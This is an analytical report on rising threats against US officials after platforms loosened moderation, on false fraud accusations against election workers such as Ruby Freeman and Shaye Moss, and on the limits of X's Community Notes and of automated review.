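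Errors in the AI labels probably don't explain the rise. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, CCDH used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, checked a sample by hand and found an accuracy of about 79%. That figure presumably applies to the flagged comments, because a 21% error rate across all 8 million comments would mean 1.7 million errors, and the models flagged only about 102,000. If so, about 1,400 of the earlier threats and 6,000 of the later ones were real, which is still about a fourfold increase. The ratio would change only if the models' error rate differed between the two periods.

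The number of comments matters more, because the count of threats can rise when more people comment, even if they are no nastier than before. Growth in commenting could account for the whole increase in threats only if about 6.5 million of the 8 million comments came after the change. That seems unlikely, but a smaller shift could account for part of the increase. The collection may also be missing more of the older comments, because users and moderators had longer to delete them.

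It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from weaker filters. If people wrote the same number of threats in both periods, the old system must have removed at least 76% of them, since only 1,800 of 7,600 or more stayed up. WIRED reports that, by Meta's own figures, its proactive enforcement fell by roughly half. Halving the removals would turn 1,800 visible threats into 7,600 if people had written 13,400 in each period and the share that Meta removed had fallen from 87% to 43%. That is possible, but 87% would be a very high removal rate. An internal estimate that Haugen leaked in 2021 put the share of violence and incitement that Facebook acted on at about 0.6%. The software had improved by 2024, and politicians may delete comments on their own pages, but the gap between 0.6% and 87% is so wide that people very probably wrote more threats as well.

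The figures for threats against President Trump support this reading. These threats rose by a factor of 2.4, from 800 to 1,900, while threats against members of Congress rose by a factor of 4.2. A weaker filter alone should have increased both by about the same factor. The earlier period included the campaign and an attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, which probably made its total unusually high. Weaker enforcement may also have encouraged people to write more threats, in which case the two causes overlap.

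Threats also grew in channels Meta does not control. Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026) quotes a New York Times investigation that found thousands of violent threats against officials between 2024 and August 2026, sent by post, voicemail and text message as well as online. Officeholders said the problem was getting worse. Changes to Facebook's filters could have increased the threats sent by post, voicemail or text only indirectly, by making politics angrier in general.

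### The 2026 midterms

Christopher reports that before the midterms CCDH examined replies on X, formerly Twitter, to posts by ten candidates in close races. It found that violent threats and wishes of harm had risen fivefold, with hundreds of replies calling for violence. Ten candidates are a small sample, and CCDH picked races that attract the most anger. Replies of every kind also increase as a vote approaches. X's owner, Elon Musk, had dismissed much of its moderation staff years earlier, so the campaign probably contributed more to the rise than any new weakening of the filters did. If so, politics alone can multiply threats by as much as CCDH found on Facebook.

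The Center for the Study of Organized Hate tested how X handled dehumanising posts and violent threats against Muslims. Its report, *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), found that X enforced its remaining rules inconsistently.

Some of the posts that Christopher found on Facebook after the Democrats' victory would be hard for any filter to classify. One showed a sniper with the caption "Vote from the rooftops", a euphemism for taking up arms when elections fail. A current language model could recognise this if someone explained the slogan. Another post predicted that Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected Muslim senator from Michigan, "won't be around too long", which might be a threat or a prediction that he will lose the next election. A high threshold for removal rightly lets that post through, but a reviewer could still check the author's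 other posts.

The threats did not lead to unrest after the vote. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, concluded that the results raised tensions in political communities but did not spur disruptive activity. As in Kenya in 2013, there was much violent talk and little violence, but individual threats could still do harm. A single attacker can kill a candidate, and a candidate who cancels public meetings loses the chance to meet voters even if nobody attacks.

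*US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, assessed how Meta, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok had prepared. It found that every major platform now used AI, in some cases for moderation, and that the companies had disclosed little about how they tested it or how far it had replaced people. They had also cut professional fact-checking and safety teams in favour of automated systems and notes written by users. ISD accepts that these can work at greater scale, but says that relying on them during a fast-moving election is untested.

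Meta has said more than most companies about its AI, but outsiders cannot check its claims. In 2025 it reported that large language models outperformed human reviewers in some policy areas, and that it was using them to clear harmless posts from reviewers' queues. By December it planned to move most of its enforcement to such models over the next few years. If they are as good as Meta reports, it could lower its threshold for threats again without making as many mistakes as before.

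### Fewer mistakes against more threats

Meta almost certainly removed fewer harmless posts in the United States after January 2025, and CCDH's counts make it very likely that more threats stayed visible under politicians' posts. These findings can't be weighed against each other to judge whether the change was worthwhile for threats. Meta's error figures cover every kind of rule, from nudity to drug sales, and its precision figures cover the whole world, while CCDH's counts cover 100 prominent politicians.

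The trade-off is also largely avoidable for threats. The 7,600 violent comments that CCDH found after the change come to about 42 a day across 100 politicians. At 100 comments an hour, one person could read a day's comments in about half an hour. Even if nine in ten flags were wrong, the work would take a little over four hours a day. The cost rule allows a very low threshold for sending comments to a human reviewer, whatever threshold Meta sets for automatic removal. This kind of review would find the dangerous posts and leave harmless ones online. Extending it to every school board member and poll worker would cost far more, but the difficulty would be staffing rather than free speech.

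Meta could measure the remaining harm by running its old filters on a random sample of current posts without letting them remove anything. Independent reviewers would then judge every post on which the old and new settings disagreed. The harmless posts would be mistakes the change had prevented, and the real threats would be ones it had let through. Meta would need to publish the results separately for violence and incitement, and count how often the person threatened saw the post. A second random sample, from posts neither version flagged, would show how much both miss.

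To establish why threats rose, researchers would need the number of threats per 1,000 comments, including those that Meta removed, for several years before and after January 2025. They could compare these rates with those on platforms that did not change their rules at the same time, and with threats sent by post or telephone. They would need to choose the platforms carefully. In a separate study of threats to officials, ISD found that Bluesky and Reddit, whose users lean left, hosted more threats against right-wing officials, while X hosted disproportionately many against left-wing ones. A change of government could therefore raise threats on one platform and lower them on another without any change in moderation.

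Researchers cannot obtain most of this data without Meta's help. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from large platforms, but the United States has no equivalent law, and ISD notes that platforms there share data only voluntarily.

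## False accusations against US election workers

The people who check in voters and count ballots are mostly local employees and temporary workers. Few of them expect strangers to learn their names, and unlike members of Congress, they don't have staff to read their comments and deal with threats. Since 2020, people who suspected fraud have published videos of several of these workers before anyone had checked what the videos showed.

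### Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss

On the night of 3 November 2020, Ruby Freeman, a temporary election worker, and her daughter Wandrea "Shaye" Moss, a supervisor, were processing postal ballots at State Farm Arena in Atlanta. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Report of Investigation* (2023) reconstructs the evening from interviews and the full security footage. At 10:29 p.m. Freeman put a box of ballots under a table while journalists were in the room. Someone announced that work was stopping for the night, most of the staff went home, and the journalists and party observers left at 10:46. A manager was then asked by phone to have the remaining workers carry on. At 11:03 they took the boxes back out and resumed scanning.

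Rudy Giuliani, then Donald Trump's lawyer, alleged that the footage showed the two women pulling illegal ballots from hidden "suitcases" and scanning the same batch several times. The last part of the footage showed workers fetching boxes from under a table after the observers had gone, but the earlier part explained this by showing Freeman put a box there in front of the press. Investigators from three agencies watched the whole recording and found no fraud. Georgia's counties also audited every vote by hand, and neither the audit nor a later recount turned up fraudulent ballots.

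A second accusation was based on screenshots that appeared to show Freeman confessing on Instagram, but the account was fake. Somebody sent the screenshots to a state senator, who passed them to the Secretary of State, and the state opened a fraud investigation into both women. A man later admitted to the FBI that the account and its contents were fake.

By 8 December Freeman had received more than 500 emails and text messages. Strangers were sending pizzas to her house and phoning her neighbours to ask about her. WSB-TV reported that Trump called Freeman a "known scammer" in a recorded call to Georgia's secretary of state. *Georgia poll workers accused in Trump-backed conspiracy theories cleared of election fraud* (Bruggeman, 2023) describes threats of violence against both women.

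The State Election Board formally dismissed the case on 20 June 2023, after state officials had rejected the fraud claims for two and a half years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That December a jury ordered Giuliani to pay the women $148 million for defamation. He had paid them nothing by November 2024, according to Michigan Public's *An influencer thought someone dropping off ballots was 'suspect.'* (2024), and the two sides settled the following January.

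Another Georgia election worker went into hiding within four days of the 2020 vote, after a widely shared video appeared to show the worker throwing away a ballot. The discarded paper was a sheet of voter instructions (Kertscher, 2020, *Georgia election worker falsely accused of discarding ballot is in hiding*).

### X's Election Integrity Community

In October 2024 America PAC, which Elon Musk had founded to support Trump's campaign, opened an "Election Integrity Community" on X. It invited users to share "potential instances of voter fraud and irregularities", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. By Election Day it had about 65,000 members, who could post directly to the group.

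On 29 October a man in Easton, Pennsylvania, filmed the town's acting postmaster carrying a bin of postal ballots into the Northampton County courthouse. Although the bin was labelled "United States Postal Service" and a voice off camera said the man was with the post office, as The Dispatch notes, a post on X read "We need to identify this guy" and gave the state on his number plate, according to Lead Stories (2024). The video zoomed in on his face and had nearly six million views by 2 November. CBS News' *In Elon Musk's "election integrity" community on X, false claims proliferate* reports that members of the community tried to identify him, and he received threats.

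A video of the Northampton County postmaster delivering ballots went up on Tuesday night. The county executive confirmed on Thursday morning, about a day and a half later, that the postmaster was doing his job, according to Postal Times' *Video of Northampton County postmaster delivering ballots subject of misinformation* (2024). The man who filmed the video had promised to take it down if he was wrong, but it was still online on 2 November.

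In Lincoln, Nebraska, anonymous users filmed a voter dropping off a ballot and called him a "ballot mule", meaning someone paid to stuff drop boxes. The video had more than 1.5 million views before a local election official said he was voting for the first time, according to the newsletter Indicator. The local Republican Party also corrected the claim, but its post reached far fewer people. An Atlanta man had already sued over *2000 Mules*, the film that popularised the idea of mules, because it wrongly accused him. Its distributor withdrew the film, apologised and paid him, according to The New York Sun's *Elon Musk's Online 'Election Integrity' Community Quickly Flooded With Accusations of Fraud*.

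After a Democratic rally in Houston, social media users misidentified a former party organiser as the woman shown shouting at a small child in a video. The organiser, who looked nothing like the woman in the video, received death threats, and someone posted her mother's address, according to the Associated Press's *A look at false and misleading claims surrounding the 2024 election*.

Accusations against individuals were probably a small part of what the community published. Indicator collected all 491 posts from four ten-minute periods on Election Day and one the next morning. Most of them repeated more popular posts from elsewhere on X, and the most common subject was temporary problems with machines and polling places. All but one came from pro-Trump accounts.

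### Community Notes, Grok and ranking

X relies on its users for corrections. Anyone in its Community Notes programme can write a note on a misleading post, but X shows the note only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The postmaster video got a note, but only one of the 491 posts in Indicator's sample had one.

CCDH (2024) examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which somebody had written an accurate Community Note. X had not shown the note on 209 (74%) of them. Where a note did appear, the post got 13 times as many views as the note, according to Fortune (2024). ISD (2025) found a median delay of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appeared, while most people see a post in its first hours.

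X's Community Notes can fail even on a simple question of fact, as happened during a vote count in Los Angeles in June 2026. During an update of the mayoral results, the Associated Press feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates and, a minute later, the votes for a second group that included the conservative Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot in between. Posts claimed that Pratt had won none of the 24,000, and one added that doors needed "to be kicked in". In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta counted 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Of the 60 notes, 51 were accurate and cited evidence such as the county's own results, but X showed none. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters split along party lines.

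Grok, X's chatbot, spread voter-fraud conspiracy theories in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In the Los Angeles case, it first called the result anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete, and it gave the right answer once corrections were online. DiResta attributes the early error to Grok finding mostly the rumour itself in the first hours. It was therefore least reliable when most people were reading the posts.

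X's part in spreading the claims is hard to measure, because view counts do not separate recommendations from ordinary sharing. The clearest evidence is in ISD's *Claims around foreign nationals illegally voting attempt to sow doubt* (2024), which reports that X sent a push notification in October 2024 promoting a post by someone who claimed to have voted illegally as a foreigner, and that the post passed 11.7 million views.

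### VoteAlert and the 2026 midterms

True the Vote, a Texas group that promotes claims of widespread fraud, launched an app called VoteAlert in September 2024. Users reported "suspicious" activity and read other people's allegations in a feed, according to KVIA. IT Brew (2024) describes a flaw, found by WIRED, that let anyone who looked at the website's source code read the email addresses of users who had sent in reports or comments. An earlier True the Vote app had collected only 18 reports in a week, eight of them about faulty voting machines, according to People For the American Way, a liberal group that opposes True the Vote.

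Before the 2026 midterms, Trump offered a $1 million bounty for voter-fraud tips that led to a conviction, according to Will Oremus of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026). People who send wrong tips pay nothing, but formal complaints can lead to fines. Wisconsin's elections commission fined one man more than $2,400 for frivolous complaints, and he later posted a fraud claim to the X community, according to PolitiFact.

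NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that 93.1% of the X posts it examined containing false midterm claims had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Thirteen posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190. NewsGuard also found that 14 of 27 false claims first appeared on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026).

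On Election Day a programming error stopped scanners across Westchester County, New York, from accepting paper ballots, so officials told voters to put completed ballots in secure bags for later counting. Posts soon called this a Democratic plot to block Republican votes, according to the Associated Press's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman defending his seat there, told reporters there were no "shenanigans".

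According to the Associated Press's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026), some of the Democrats' supporters also spread rumours, claiming that touchscreens were switching Democratic votes to Republican ones. Officials put this down mostly to users' mistakes or badly calibrated screens.

### How many officials face threats

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, surveys local election officials every year. For its *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), researchers emailed 8,760 officials in January and February 2026 and weighted the 834 replies by region and size of jurisdiction. The margin of error is three percentage points.

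In that survey, 32% of officials reported threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38% in 2025 and more than a third in 2024. The six-point fall since 2025 is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, since the margin of error on the difference between two such surveys is about four points. But it may not mean that the job has become safer, because more than nine in ten of the officials did not reply, those who had already resigned were not asked, and the survey ended before the midterm campaign peaked.

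The 32% figure also counts demeaning comments as abuse. Fourteen percent of officials had received threats, and 65% of those had received them in person, most often at the office, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). About one official in eleven had therefore been threatened in person, which no platform's filter could have detected.

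In the survey, 74% of officials worry that false information online will make their work harder or more dangerous, though the survey does not show how many threats began with an online accusation. It also found that 45% worry about politically motivated investigations. In early 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of boxes of ballots and other material from the 2020 election in Fulton County, where Freeman and Moss had worked.

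### The case for posting openly

Reporting problems publicly has advantages. A voter whose machine is broken can warn others within minutes, while an official complaint may take days. People who think the county is corrupt have little reason to complain to it privately, and officials cannot file a public post away unseen. DiResta, a critic of X's record on elections, still supports Community Notes because some people who distrust officials and professional fact-checkers may accept a correction from other users.

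Many reports are true. Voting machines did fail in Cambria County, Pennsylvania, on Election Day 2024, as TheBlaze noted in a sympathetic article about the X community. Kate Starbird, who studies rumours at the University of Washington, told Public News Service (2024) that many rumours begin with a real fault, such as a machine recording a vote wrongly, which people then treat as proof of a plot.

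The X community probably wasn't the first to find any of these faults, since voters at a broken machine tell the poll workers, and Indicator found that most posts were second-hand. Still, there is a strong case for reporting problems with machines, queues and missing ballots quickly, and people can do so without showing a stranger's face.

Systems that check reports before publishing them lose some of that speed. The national hotline 866-OUR-VOTE has trained volunteers who answer questions and take reports, according to America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026). A caller who wrongly suspects a postmaster therefore tells one volunteer rather than six million viewers. The veterans' group 50501 Vets also collects reports, but compares rumours with official sources and publishes its rulings each morning on its *Rumor Control* page. In Kenya, Uchaguzi's volunteers reviewed reports before mapping them.

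### What an automated check would have caught

Software could do some of this checking on an open platform. It could blur faces and hide names, match posts to claims that fact-checkers have already rejected, as WhatsApp tiplines do, or delay posts accusing private people until someone has reviewed the posts. The three methods would have worked very differently in these cases.

| Case | Hide faces and names | Match known false claims | Hold accusations against people |
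|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Moss | Protects them in users' posts, not in speeches | Catches repeats only | Holds most posts, may miss the fake confession |
| Easton postmaster | Protects him | Nothing to match on the first night | Holds the post |
| Los Angeles vote count | No effect | Works after the first fact-check | No effect, since it accuses no individual |
| Westchester scanners | No effect | May label a real fault false | No effect on the fault report |

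Matching is the riskiest of the three on Election Day because, as on a tipline, it can apply an old "false" verdict to a true new report. DiResta (2026) describes the same difficulty in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Election rumours repeat the same plots so reliably that they are easy to recognise, but the facts of a new incident are hard to get because many government websites block automated visitors and officials are busy running the election.

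Holding accusations for review would have helped the postmaster most. A current model could read the label on the bin and suggest that the reviewer call the post office, which could settle the question. The label alone would not prove his innocence, since anyone can carry a postal bin.

The rule would also wrongly delay news reports and corrections that name the accused to defend them. It could delay true accusations too. In 2024 police arrested a Georgia poll worker who appears to have sent a threatening letter to frame a voter, and a post exposing that worker would have waited in the queue. A delay does less harm if the platform immediately forwards the post to election officials and holds back only publication. If publishing a false accusation is ten times as bad as delaying a true one, holding an accusation does less expected harm than publishing it when the chance that it is false exceeds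 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%.

The workload of checking accusations looks manageable. At its busiest, the X community received about 14 posts a minute, or 840 an hour. If one in 20 accused an identifiable person and each of those took ten minutes to check, seven reviewers could keep up. Fewer might be enough, because many posts were copies.

Accusations by politicians are harder to deal with. Giuliani and Trump named Freeman in statements that news organisations had good reason to cover, and hiding her name in users' posts would not have removed it from the broadcasts. A platform that held ordinary users' accusations but let politicians' accusations through would have protected the postmaster but helped Freeman much less. On X, the rule would also have to cover Musk, who replied to accounts making the false claim about Los Angeles and shared their posts.
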